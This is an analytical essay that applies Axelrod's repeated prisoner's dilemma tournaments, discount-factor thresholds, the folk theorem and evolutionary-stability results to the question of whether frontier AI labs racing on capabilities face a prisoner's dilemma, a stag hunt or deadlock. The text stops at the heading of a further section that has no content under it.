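# When results on repeated cooperation apply to competition between frontier AI labs

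## The cooperation results and the conditions they rest on

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends partly on the choices of others. Purely self-interested players can cooperate even without an authority to enforce a bargain, if they meet repeatedly and can respond to each other's actions. The evidence comes from two computer tournaments held around 1980, models of how strategies spread through a population, and theorems about repeated games.

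These results are relevant to frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far, because each lab may gain by moving faster than its rivals while all of them might be better off if everyone moved more carefully. As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google (whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind) have the strongest public models. Meta competes with them, and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek follow some months behind. Whether the results apply to these companies depends on whether the companies meet the results' assumptions.

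### The prisoner's dilemma

The basic model, the prisoner's dilemma, dates from 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later supplied the story that made it famous (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Prisoner's Dilemma*, 1997). In the story, two suspects sit in separate cells. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent.

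In the general form, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating means taking the restrained action that is best if both take it, and defecting means taking the action that gains at the other's expense. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used the following payoffs, now conventional, in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). The table shows the points for the player choosing the row.

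| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 (R, the reward) | 0 (S, the sucker's payoff) |
| Defect | 5 (T, the temptation) | 1 (P, the punishment) |

Defecting earns a player 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates, and 1 point instead of 0 if the other defects. Each player therefore does better by defecting, whatever the other does. So both defect and get 1 point each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

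Any payoffs in the order T > R > P > S produce this result. The repeated game also requires 2R > T + S, so that the players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other. With these numbers, taking turns yields an average of 2.5 points a round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation. The two players' payoffs need not be equal or even measurable in the same units. Cooperation also need not be good for anyone else. One of Axelrod's examples is a pair of firms that keep their prices high at the consumer's expense.

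Repetition alone does not remove the problem. If both players know that they will play exactly 200 rounds, neither has a reason to cooperate in round 200, because the other cannot respond later. Since both will defect in round 200 whatever happens before it, neither has a reason to cooperate in round 199 either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so both players defect from the start. This argument fails only if there is no last round or the players do not know which round is last.

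### Two computer tournaments

Axelrod wanted to know how to play the repeated game well, so he invited people who had published on game theory to submit programs to play it. He reported the results in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980) and those of a second, larger contest in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1980).

The first tournament drew fourteen entries from psychologists, economists, political scientists, mathematicians and sociologists. Each program played every other program, a copy of itself, and a program that chose at random. Every match lasted exactly 200 moves, and the entrants knew this. Two programs that always cooperated with each other would score 600 points apiece, and two that never did would score 200. Anatol Rapoport of the University of Toronto submitted the winner, tit for tat, which had the highest total score over all its matches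 and was the shortest program in the tournament. Tit for tat cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's previous move. It averaged 504 points a match.

For the second tournament, Axelrod sent all the entrants an analysis of the first. Sixty-two entries arrived from six countries, from computer hobbyists as well as professors. This time the players did not know when a match would end. The rules gave each move a 0.00346 chance of being the last, for a median match length of 200 moves. In practice, Axelrod drew five lengths from that distribution beforehand (63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 moves) and used them for every pair. Anyone could have entered tit for tat, but only Rapoport did, and it won again. Later studies have qualified both victories. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) traces the first partly to the format and the scoring. *Reviving, reproducing,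 and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports 25,000 reruns of the second, of which tit for tat won about 63 percent.

Axelrod credited tit for tat's success to four of its properties. One is that it never defects before its opponent does, which he called being nice. In the first tournament, the top eight places all went to nice programs, which averaged between 472 and 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. In the second tournament, fourteen of the top fifteen were nice. A match from the first tournament shows why the others did badly. A program called JOSS played tit for tat, except that it defected at random after one in ten of the opponent's cooperative moves. Against tit for tat, it first did this on the sixth move. Tit for tat retaliated, JOSS retaliated in return, and the two went on defecting in turn. A second random defection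 on move 25 locked both into defection for the rest of the match. JOSS finished with 241 points and tit for tat with 236, when each could have had about 600.

Tit for tat is also retaliatory. The second tournament included a program called TESTER, which defected on the first move as a probe. If the opponent ever retaliated, TESTER cooperated and then played tit for tat. If the opponent did not, TESTER soon began defecting on every other move. Programs that were slow to retaliate lost heavily to it. The remaining two properties are forgiveness and clarity. Tit for tat is forgiving because it punishes a defection once and then resumes cooperating, and it is clear because opponents can quickly work out that exploiting it does not benefit them.

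Whether these results apply to competitors depends on what each player is trying to maximize. Tit for tat cannot outscore its opponent in a match, because it never defects more often than the opponent does. It won on total score by drawing many opponents into long runs of 3 points a round and losing narrowly to the rest. That is a success only for a player who cares about its own total. If both players care only about the difference between their scores, one side's gain is the other's loss, and constant defection is best however long the game lasts.

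The entrants to the first tournament also behaved more cooperatively than theory predicts. They knew which move would be the last, so by strict backward reasoning every program should have defected from the start. Yet none of the eight leading programs was the first to defect before the closing moves. This may be encouraging about how people play, but it doesn't prove that a known end is harmless, since a program that never defected until move 200 would still have gained by defecting then.

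### How much the future has to matter

In the second tournament, the chance that a match would continue after any given move was 0.99654, so the future counted for almost as much as the present. The results cannot show what happens when the future counts for less, but we can work that out with a little algebra.

The discount factor, written δ, is the weight a player gives to the next round relative to this one. It reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be no next round. One point in every round is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, which sums to 1/(1 − δ). This total is 2 points at δ = 1/2 and 10 points at δ = 0.9.

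Take first the harshest way of responding to a defection. A player using grim trigger cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. Someone who faces grim trigger has two courses worth comparing. To go on cooperating brings R in every round, worth R/(1 − δ) in all. To defect brings T now and P in every later round, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

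Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

The defector gains 2 points in the current round and loses 2 points in every later round. The total loss is at least as large as the gain if each round counts for at least half as much as the one before it. The comparison is the same in every round, so a player who has no reason to defect now has no reason to plan to defect later.

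No punishment is heavier than permanent defection, so no strategy can sustain steady mutual cooperation between two players at a lower δ than grim trigger can. Axelrod (2000), in *On Six Advances in Cooperation Theory*, therefore treats grim trigger as setting the minimum δ for conditional cooperation. With these payoffs, that minimum is 1/2.

Tit for tat needs more. It has a memory of only one move, and Axelrod used this to show that only two ways of exploiting it need checking: defecting always, and alternating between defection and cooperation. If neither pays, nothing else does. Constant defection earns the same against tit for tat as against grim trigger and leads to the same threshold of 1/2. Alternation earns T, then S, then T again, which adds up to (T + δS)/(1 − δ²). Setting this against R/(1 − δ) gives

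δ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = (5 − 3)/(3 − 0) = 2/3.

The second fraction reflects a player's option to defect once, gain 2 points, lose 3 by accepting the sucker's payoff in the next round, and then return to mutual cooperation. This is worthwhile unless the later loss counts for at least two-thirds as much as a loss today. Tit for tat therefore sustains cooperation when δ is at least as large as the greater of the two fractions, here 2/3. The totals for three values of δ show how the best response to tit for tat changes.

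| δ | Always cooperate | Alternate | Always defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 30.0 | 26.3 | 14.0 |
| 0.6 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 6.5 |
| 0.3 | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

At δ = 0.6, the threat of permanent retaliation would keep both players cooperating, but tit for tat would not, because it forgives so readily that a single defection brings little punishment.

Both thresholds depend on the payoffs chosen for illustration. If the temptation payoff rises from 5 to 5.9, which still satisfies the definition of the game, the threshold for grim trigger rises from 0.50 to 0.59 and the one for tit for tat from 0.67 to 0.97. Anyone applying the results to an actual industry therefore has to address how large the gain from defecting is there, and cannot reuse the figures of one-half and two-thirds.

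In practice, a more durable relationship raises δ. Axelrod's best-known case is the trench warfare of the First World War, where front-line soldiers often defied their high commands by not shooting to kill as long as the other side did the same. The same small units faced each other for long periods, and they needed no friendship or agreement to cooperate. His opposite case is a manufacturer close to bankruptcy, whose customers suddenly find reasons not to pay their bills.

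### What the folk theorem leaves open

An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Two players who both use grim trigger are in equilibrium when δ is at least 1/2, and two who both use tit for tat are in equilibrium when δ is at least 2/3. These are instances of a much more general result called the folk theorem. By this theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain, as an equilibrium of the repeated game, any pattern of play that gives each of them more on average than it could secure alone.

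In the game above, a player can always secure 1 point a round by defecting. Mutual cooperation gives each player more than that, at 3 points a round. So does a pattern in which both cooperate in half the rounds and both defect in the rest, for an average of 2 points. Both players also do better than 1 point if the first defects in every third round while the second always cooperates. The first then averages 3.67 points and the second 2, which the second accepts because the alternative is 1. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for any fraction between none and all, there is an equilibrium in which the players cooperate in that fraction of the rounds.

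Permanent mutual defection is at the bottom of that range, and it remains an equilibrium however patient the players are. If the other player is certain to defect in every round, a cooperative move earns 0 instead of 1 and does not improve later payoffs. The folk theorem therefore shows that cooperation is possible, but not that it is likely. Two labs could meet every condition for cooperation and still race because each correctly expects the other to race, and neither would be making a mistake. The theorem does not explain how players come to expect one pattern of play rather than another.

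An equilibrium is subgame perfect when every threat in it would be worth carrying out if the occasion arose. Grim trigger meets this condition, because once both players expect defection, defecting is the best response. Tit for tat generally does not. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other is supposed to retaliate, which starts an endless alternation of defections. Ignoring the accident would restore cooperation at once, and when δ exceeds 2/3 that is worth more than retaliating. The same patience that makes cooperation under tit for tat stable therefore makes its punishment unattractive to carry out. A lab that announced a policy of strict reciprocity would face the same temptation to overlook a rival's first breach.

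### Scoring well, spreading, and being sustainable

Axelrod's tournaments measured how well each strategy scored against a given set of opponents, and a different set can reverse the ranking. Tit for two tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament with an average of 532 points if anyone had entered it. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, but it came twenty-fourth because other entrants had written programs that exploited strategies that were slow to retaliate. Axelrod also proved that no strategy is best against all opponents when the future matters enough.

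Population models track which strategies spread as successful players multiply or are imitated. Axelrod simulated a thousand further generations of the second tournament, in which each program's share of the next generation depended on its score in the current one. HARRINGTON, the only program in the top fifteen that was not nice, increased its share for about two hundred generations. Then the weak programs it had been exploiting died out, and it died out too. Tit for tat stayed in the lead throughout.

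He also worked out how cooperation could get started among players who always defect. At δ = 0.9, such players earn 10 points against each other. A newcomer using tit for tat earns 9 against one of them and 30 against another newcomer, so tit for tat does better when more than one in 21 of its encounters are with other newcomers. This result assumes a large population with many separate encounters. A handful of companies is not such a population, and a lab that chooses badly may not get many chances to copy more successful ones.

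The thresholds for δ and the folk theorem concern which outcomes players can sustain, given what they expect of each other. They have little to do with tournament success. Grim trigger sustains cooperation under the least favorable conditions of any strategy, yet it came seventh of fourteen in the first tournament and fifty-second of sixty-two in the second, the worst result of the thirty-nine nice programs. Axelrod attributes this to its opponents having no warning of the threat. Once an exploratory defection had set it off, cooperation could not be restored.

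The results about what is sustainable are the most useful for frontier labs, because applying them doesn't require guessing which strategies are in use. They can rule out cooperation where the conditions fail, but meeting the conditions shows only that cooperation could last.

### The conditions to check

Axelrod stated several of the conditions openly. His players cannot make enforceable commitments, cannot change each other's payoffs, and can neither eliminate the other player nor leave the game. Other conditions enter through the algebra or through the design of the tournaments. These are the ones that matter most for competition between labs:

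- Each player's payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, with T > R > P > S and 2R > T + S. A player who prefers to cooperate whenever the other does is in a different game, the stag hunt, in which the obstacle is doubt about the other player and there is no temptation to overcome.
- The future is open-ended and carries enough weight. A known last round starts the backward unraveling. With the standard payoffs, a δ below 1/2 rules out steady mutual cooperation under any punishment.
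- Nobody can win once and for all. Both derivations charge the defector for its defection in later rounds, and a defector whose lead puts it beyond retaliation never pays.
- Moves are visible, and soon. In the model each player learns the other's move before choosing again, so the temptation payoff lasts for one round. A defection that stays hidden for longer earns it for longer.
- Errors are rare. When Axelrod reran the first tournament with 1 percent of moves misperceived, tit for tat still came first, but there was a good deal more defection all round. Between two players using grim trigger, a single misreading would end cooperation for good.
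- The players are few and similar. All the results above are for pairs. With more players, as Axelrod notes from the work of the psychologist Robyn Dawes, the harm from one defection spreads over many, the defector may be anonymous, and no player controls what another receives. A lab that slows down also does so toward all its rivals at once, and cannot reward one while punishing another. Unequal payoffs do not destroy the game, but they give each player its own threshold: under grim trigger, a player for whom mutual defection is worth 2 points instead of 1 needs a δ of 2/3, where its rival needs only 1/2.

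## How robust the tournament and evolutionary results are

Tit for tat won both of Axelrod's tournaments and stayed in the lead when he simulated a thousand further generations. Researchers have since rerun the tournaments with other rules and opponents and found that its success depends heavily on both. The clearest evolutionary results require large populations and many generations, whereas there are only a few frontier labs and few generations of them.

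### Other rules and other payoffs

Rapoport and colleagues used the published scores of the first tournament to work out which programs would have won a two-stage contest. They divided the fifteen programs (the fourteen entries and the random one) into three groups of five, in all 756,756 possible ways, and sent each group's winner to a three-way final. Tit for tat reached the final more often than any other program, in 42 percent of the contests, but won only 11 percent of them. The program that came second in the original tournament won 30 percent, and the one that came sixth won 25 percent.

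This is because both of those programs cooperated with tit for tat for 198 moves and defected on the last two. They each earned 198 × 3 + 5 + 1 = 600 points, the same as they would have earned from full cooperation, but left tit for tat with 595. A five-point difference hardly matters over fifteen matches, but it decides a final between programs that otherwise cooperate fully.

Tit for tat won the original contest largely because of two lower-ranked programs, which Axelrod called kingmakers. It scored 597 against each of them. The other seven programs in the top eight scored between 158 and 601 against one kingmaker and between 307 and 433 against the other. When Rapoport and colleagues had only the top eight play each other, tit for tat tied for last place.

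The measure of success matters even more. Tit for tat can never outscore its opponent in a match, so it comes last when programs are ranked by wins. In the first tournament, the rankings by points and by wins were almost unrelated (a correlation of −0.10). In a 2004 tournament with 223 programs, the correlation was −0.45, so programs that won more matches tended to score fewer points.

That 2004 tournament also let entrants submit several programs each. According to Glynatsi and Knight's *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance* (2020), a team from Southampton University entered 60 programs that could recognize one another and colluded to raise one member's score, and three of them took the top places.

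Rapoport and colleagues cite experiments from the 1960s in which cooperation ranged from 27 to 77 percent across seven versions of the prisoner's dilemma with different payoffs. Cooperation was lowest in the version with T = 50, R = 1, P = −1 and S = −50. The formulas for grim trigger and tit for tat both give a minimum δ of 49/51, or about 0.96, for that game, so the low rate of cooperation is not surprising.

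Axelrod's finding that nice programs do well held almost completely in the two-stage contests. The eight programs he classed as nice won 99.7 percent of them, although the two most successful were nice only until the closing moves.

### Other opponents

The programs in the second tournament were unusually cooperative. Knight and colleagues found that they cooperated on 75 percent of their moves. The entrants knew that tit for tat had won the first tournament, and many wrote programs that resembled it or cooperated well with it.

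Tit for tat is hard to beat when most of its opponents come from the original 63 strategies. Knight and colleagues added every possible combination of one to four newer strategies, drawn from a library of 209, to the original field. Tit for tat won between 61 and 85 percent of the nearly 79 million resulting tournaments. But when all 209 joined at once, it came 57th of 272. Most of the top places went to strategies tuned for the game by machine learning. The best original entry, in 16th place, was Otto Borufsen's variant of tit for tat, which can break out of alternating retaliation and checks every 25 moves whether its opponent looks random or hostile. Even in the original field, tit for tat fell to 28th when each move had a 1 percent chance of being flipped.

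Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, went further and varied the whole set of competing strategies. In each of 11,400 trials, they drew between 3 and 195 strategies at random from a pool of 195 and ran four tournaments with them. One had a fixed length, one had random errors, one had a random ending, and one had both random errors and a random ending. No strategy did well in all four types. In the fixed-length tournaments, ten of the fifteen best were trained programs, and two others used the known match length to defect in the last two rounds. Tit for tat typically finished about a third of the way down the ranking.

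The winners' habits agree only partly with the advice that Axelrod drew from his tournaments.

| Axelrod's advice | What the winners did |
|---|---|
| Don't be the first to defect | Followed this when matches were long and free of errors |
| Reciprocate both cooperation and defection | Retaliated readily in short matches, and forgave more when there were errors |
| Don't be envious | Were a little envious, probably by exploiting weak opponents while cooperating with strong ones |
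| Don't be too clever | Were often complex |
| (none) | Cooperated about as often as the average participant |

The last habit may explain tit for tat's early success, since a program that copies its opponents ends up close to the average. It also limits what we can learn from such studies, because the pool of 195 consists of programs that researchers found interesting, and nobody knows whether real competitors resemble them.

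Match length had a large effect. Glynatsi and Knight found that programs that mostly defect took over the top places once the chance of the match ending reached about 10 percent a turn, which corresponds to a δ of 0.9, well above the 2/3 threshold for tit for tat. Two players who both use tit for tat would have no reason to defect even at δ = 0.8. In a mixed field, though, many opponents do not punish defection effectively, and a short match leaves little time for mutual cooperation to make up for the points that a defector takes from those opponents. A δ above the threshold therefore makes cooperation sustainable between players who expect it of each other, but does not make it the best policy against everyone.

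### Why no strategy is safe from replacement

A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once nearly everyone uses it, no rare alternative can spread. Write V(A, B) for what A earns against B. Strategy A is stable if, for every alternative B, either V(A, A) > V(B, A), or the two are equal and V(A, B) > V(B, B). Axelrod's weaker test requires only that no alternative earn more against A than A earns against itself. Tit for tat passes that test when δ is at least 2/3, but many other strategies earn as much against tit for tat as it earns against itself.

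Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, showed that such ties undermine every pure strategy, meaning every strategy that does not choose its moves at random. When a strategy plays a copy of itself, most of its instructions go unused, so a mutant that differs only in those instructions earns exactly as much as the original. If a third strategy then triggers those instructions, the mutant may do better than the original.

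Three strategies are enough to show this: tit for tat, the more forgiving tit for two tats, and suspicious tit for tat, which defects first and then copies its opponent. The table gives the total that the strategy in each row earns, with the standard payoffs and δ = 0.9.

| | Against tit for tat | Against tit for two tats | Against suspicious tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 30.0 | 30.0 | 23.7 |
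| Tit for two tats | 30.0 | 30.0 | 27.0 |
| Suspicious tit for tat | 26.3 | 32.0 | 10.0 |

In a population of tit for tat, tit for two tats earns the same 30 points as everyone else. If a few suspicious players keep appearing, it earns more against them than tit for tat does, because it does not retaliate against their opening defection, so it spreads. Once it is common, the suspicious players earn 32 points while the others earn 30, so they spread too.

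Permanent defection can be invaded in the same way. Suspicious tit for tat plays exactly like a constant defector when it meets one, but it earns 32 points against tit for two tats, where the constant defector earns 17.6. Boyd (1989), in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, later showed that a pure strategy can be stable if players always have some chance of making a mistake. Mistakes make players follow instructions that would otherwise go unused, so a stable strategy has to be the best response to itself after every possible history.

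Without such protection, populations tend to cycle through the same strategies. Baek, Jeong and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity*, traced the steps in a population of 100. Among constant defectors, a single tit-for-tat player's strategy has a 1.3 percent chance of eventually taking over, compared with 1 percent for a mutant with no advantage. Once everyone plays tit for tat, unconditional cooperators can move in, because they avoid the long runs of retaliation that follow an accidental defection. Defectors then exploit the unconditional cooperators, and the population returns to constant defection.

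Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, found conditions under which the cycle of cooperation and defection nearly stops. In his simulations, each player occasionally adopts a random new strategy. Otherwise, it compares its payoff with that of a randomly chosen player, and the higher the other player's payoff, the more likely it is to copy that player's strategy. With 100 players and rare mutation, payoffs stayed low in many versions of the prisoner's dilemma. With 1,000 players and a mutation rate of 1 percent, every version reached full cooperation or, where taking turns gives a higher payoff, perfect alternation. Large populations maintain a variety of reciprocating strategies, which slows the drift toward unconditional cooperation. In a population of 100, more mutation instead shortened the cooperative periods.

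The evidence on population size is mixed. Murase and Baek (2020), in *Five rules for friendly rivalry in direct reciprocity*, identified strategies with a three-round memory that they argue are robust in populations of any size, though for a game in which players do not discount the future.

### What the simulations added to the theory

The game theorist Ken Binmore doubts that the simulations established much. Binmore (1998), reviewing Axelrod's *The Complexity of Cooperation*, pointed out that several authors had proved the folk theorem in the early 1950s. Game theorists therefore knew, more than 25 years before Axelrod wrote, that cooperation could be an equilibrium of a repeated game, and exactly which other outcomes could be. Binmore does credit Axelrod with drawing attention to evolution as a way of selecting one of the many equilibria the theorem allows.

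He does not think that the selection favors tit for tat in particular. When the economist Bruce Linster repeated Axelrod's simulation with an infinitely repeated game, tit for tat was the most common survivor but made up only a little over a sixth of the population. When Linster varied the starting proportions systematically, it was the most common strategy in only about a quarter of cases. When he started with all 26 of the simplest strategies, grim trigger usually ended up with more than half the population.

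Much longer simulations by Daniel Probst favored what Binmore calls mean machines. The simplest mean machine defects until its opponent also defects, then starts to cooperate. Two of these machines cooperate with each other from the second round on, so Probst's result counts against niceness more than against cooperation.

In *Twenty Years on*, Hoffmann (2000) reviewed later studies that varied seven of Axelrod's assumptions, including the players' memory, how they learn and whom they meet, and defended his framework. Cooperation evolved in a wide range of settings, usually through some form of reciprocity but not always through tit for tat. Defection sometimes evolved too. Hoffmann argued that Axelrod aimed to find the conditions that favor cooperation, and that he and his successors produced a useful list of them. According to that list, contests that eliminate the losers harm cooperation,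 because reciprocators never win a match. This finding bears directly on business rivalry.

Hoffmann's defense is partly persuasive, because we can check a list of conditions against an industry. But the defense does not resolve Binmore's complaint that a simulation's outcome depends on where it starts, and that complaint matters more when there are only a few players.

### A population of five

The evolutionary models would apply to five competing frontier labs only if the labs behaved like a population in which successful strategies spread by imitation over many generations.

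A population of five is too small for selection to work reliably. A new strategy with no advantage has a one in 1,000 chance of taking over a population of 1,000, but a one in five chance in a population of five. Luck would decide much of what survived. Hoffmann cites simulations by David Fogel in which the number of players made little difference, but Fogel's players were programs that evolved over many generations.

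Small numbers also change how cooperation can begin. Suppose the five labs play the standard game in pairs, with δ = 0.9. If one plays tit for tat and four always defect, the reciprocator earns 36 points in total and each of the others earns 44. If two play tit for tat, they earn 57 each and the other three earn 48. Reciprocating therefore pays off only if two labs change course at about the same time, each expecting the other to do so. The evolutionary models leave out this problem of communication and trust. The calculation also favors cooperation because it assumes that each lab can treat every rival separately.

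Imitation is harder for labs than for simulated players, who can see what another player earned and copy its whole strategy. A lab can see a rival's revenue but not an accident that the rival's caution prevented. It also cannot observe the rival's strategy directly, and tit for tat, grim trigger and unconditional cooperation all look the same until somebody defects.

In Axelrod's simulation, the exploitative program HARRINGTON grew more common for about two hundred generations, until it had no programs left to exploit. Labs that revised their policies every month would take almost 17 years to go through that many generations.

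Companies can think ahead, unlike the simulated players. This is why the equilibrium results apply to labs better than the evolutionary ones do. The equilibrium results require players who understand their situation, and they hold for as few as two players. They support the claim that reciprocity is one pattern labs could sustain if the conditions hold, but not a forecast that it will emerge, because mutual defection is also an equilibrium and five labs that start out racing have no evolutionary process to move them from defection to reciprocity.

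## Whether AI labs face a prisoner's dilemma

The tournaments and most of the theory assume a prisoner's dilemma. Whether frontier labs are in one depends on how each lab would rank four outcomes: both labs hold back, both race, only it races, or only the other lab races. That ranking depends on what holding back involves.

### What it would mean for a lab to cooperate

Slowing down capability work comes closest to a textbook prisoner's dilemma. The lab that slows down gives up revenue and competitive position, while all labs share the reduction in risk.

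A lab that spends on safety keeps part of the benefit. Customers want reliable models, and an accident would hurt the lab's own business, so it will do some safety work whatever its rivals do. Only spending beyond that amount requires cooperation. A lab that holds back a release loses customers, but it can still use the model internally, including to build the next one. It may appear restrained without falling behind in research.

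Whether labs face a prisoner's dilemma over sharing research depends on what they would share. A lab that learns how to stop models from deceiving users loses little by publishing the method, and it gains if this prevents an accident at a rival that would have harmed it too. It may well publish even if nobody else does. But publishing a better way to train models speeds up every lab. Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* lists a pullback in open research among the constraints on how quickly AI can scale, so secrecy about capabilities may restrain development more than openness does.

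Most of the published models, and most of what lab leaders have said, concern slowing down, where the conflict of interest is sharpest.

### Three candidate games

The same four numbers in different orders give three different games. Each row shows what one lab earns.

| | Both restrain (R) | It races alone (T) | It restrains alone (S) | Both race (P) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
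| Stag hunt | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Deadlock | 1 | 5 | 0 | 3 |

In a stag hunt, a lab prefers restraint if its rival is restrained (a payoff of 5 against 3) and racing if its rival races (1 against 0). Mutual restraint and a mutual race are both equilibria, even if the labs play only once. In deadlock, where T > P > R > S, each lab prefers to race whatever the other does, and both prefer a mutual race to mutual restraint. The labs then face no dilemma, although their race may still be bad for the rest of the world.

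In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the threat of retaliation can sustain restraint when δ is at least (T − R)/(T − P).

In the stag hunt that fraction is negative, so a lab will hold back without any threat of retaliation if it is confident enough that its rival will too. In a single round, restraint is worthwhile only if the rival has at least a one in three chance of holding back. Repetition lowers the required chance because a lab can test its rival. Suppose that both are racing, that δ is 0.9, and that one lab holds back for two rounds to see whether the other follows in the second. If the rival doesn't follow, the lab loses 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 points and goes back to racing. If the rival does follow and both continue, the lab loses 1 point in the first round and gains 4 in every later one, for a net gain of 35 after discounting. The test is worthwhile if it has more than about a 5 percent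 chance of success, provided that the lab can see what its rival does and can survive two bad rounds.

In deadlock, a lab can guarantee itself at least 3 points a round by racing, so no equilibrium can give it less. Mutual restraint gives each lab only 1 point, and taking turns racing while the other holds back averages 2.5. Repeating the game therefore cannot produce restraint, which would require a change in the payoffs, for instance through regulation.

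### The temptation to race alone

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* states the common view that AI may be safer if all labs slow down together, but a lab that slows down alone risks defeat. This is also true of a stag hunt. The two games differ only in whether a lab would want to race if its rival were already holding back, as it would in a prisoner's dilemma.

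*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. The first to get there receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. A country that accelerates alone cuts its rival's chance of being first from one half to x, but acceleration by either country or both lowers each country's payoff by c because they share the risk. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c. If A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.25, accelerating alone gains 2 points before subtracting c. With these values, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if c is below 2 and a stag hunt if c is above 2. Once the rival has accelerated, both countries bear the risk anyway, so accelerating in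 response always gives a higher payoff than staying cautious.

A second RAND paper, Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), makes a stronger case for the dilemma. It starts with a single round between the United States and China, in which mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds "wonder weapons" (which an AI breakthrough might produce), repeated play, and preemptive strikes, each of which makes the rivalry worse. Repetition can do harm because the folk theorem allows bad outcomes as well as good ones. Conditions for cooperation appear when Root includes the cumulative risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation. Labs under the same government have little reason to fear each other's weapons, so this model suits the rivalry between American and Chinese labs better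 than the one between Anthropic and OpenAI.

The opposing argument is that the risk is already high enough to remove the temptation to race. The essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* assigns a value of zero to a world in which nobody builds superintelligence. A side that builds it alone receives a positive payoff W if the AI is safe and a negative payoff D if it causes a disaster. Racing alone is then worse than mutual restraint when the chance of disaster exceeds W/(W + |D|). That threshold is 50 percent if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10 percent if it is nine times as bad, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, similarly call the race between states a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. They argue that the assumptions that might motivate the United States to race also imply that racing is extremely dangerous.

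According to the essay, the threshold does not depend on how bad it is to lose, so fear of a rival's victory cannot turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. This is correct, but the fear does raise the amount of trust required. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20 percent and disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as winning is good, restraint is the better choice when the rival is at least 44 percent likely to reciprocate. If losing is five times as bad, the rival must be at least 71 percent likely to reciprocate.

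### A model with four variables

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would serve a state's own interest. Two states each choose once whether to race or pause, and the result depends on four variables:

- the capability gap between them (Δ), which is 0 when they are equal;
- the winner's advantage (W), where a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − W;
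- the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (C), on the same scale;
- uncertainty about the technology (σ), which makes a lead or a sprint count for less.

A rival that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that pauses and wins has none. If the rivals are equal, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, racing while the other pauses raises a rival's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. The paper's formulas then give the following payoffs.

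| C | Both pause | Race alone | Pause alone | Both race | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.08 | −0.43 | −0.33 | Stag hunt |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Pausing is always best |

The game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt when C reaches about 1.6. When C reaches about 8.9, pausing becomes a lab's best choice whatever its rival does. Either reducing W to 0.7 or raising σ to 0.2 lowers the first threshold to about 0.8. Unequal labs can choose differently. With a gap of 0.2 and a C of 2, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races.

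The formulas show only a limited amount about a moratorium because they assume that one state still wins the full prize when both pause. Pausing in the model is therefore closer to building superintelligence slowly and safely than to not building it, whereas an actual moratorium would postpone the benefits too. Roussel and colleagues also argue that C is rising in the eyes of governments, citing open letters, opinion polls and the creation of AI safety institutes. These show growing concern, but not how much advantage a government would give up because of it.

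Companies may also weigh disaster differently from states. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms whose profits rise with their own technology and fall with their rival's. When the risk is low relative to the profits from scaling, a firm keeps developing whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it stops if and only if its rival stops. A disaster reduces both firms' profits to zero, so a firm can lose no more than its own future earnings. Lab leaders who also care about their own lives and other people's should face a stag hunt at levels of risk where a pure profit maximizer would still face a prisoner's dilemma, so the game depends partly on whose preferences govern the lab.

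### The case for deadlock

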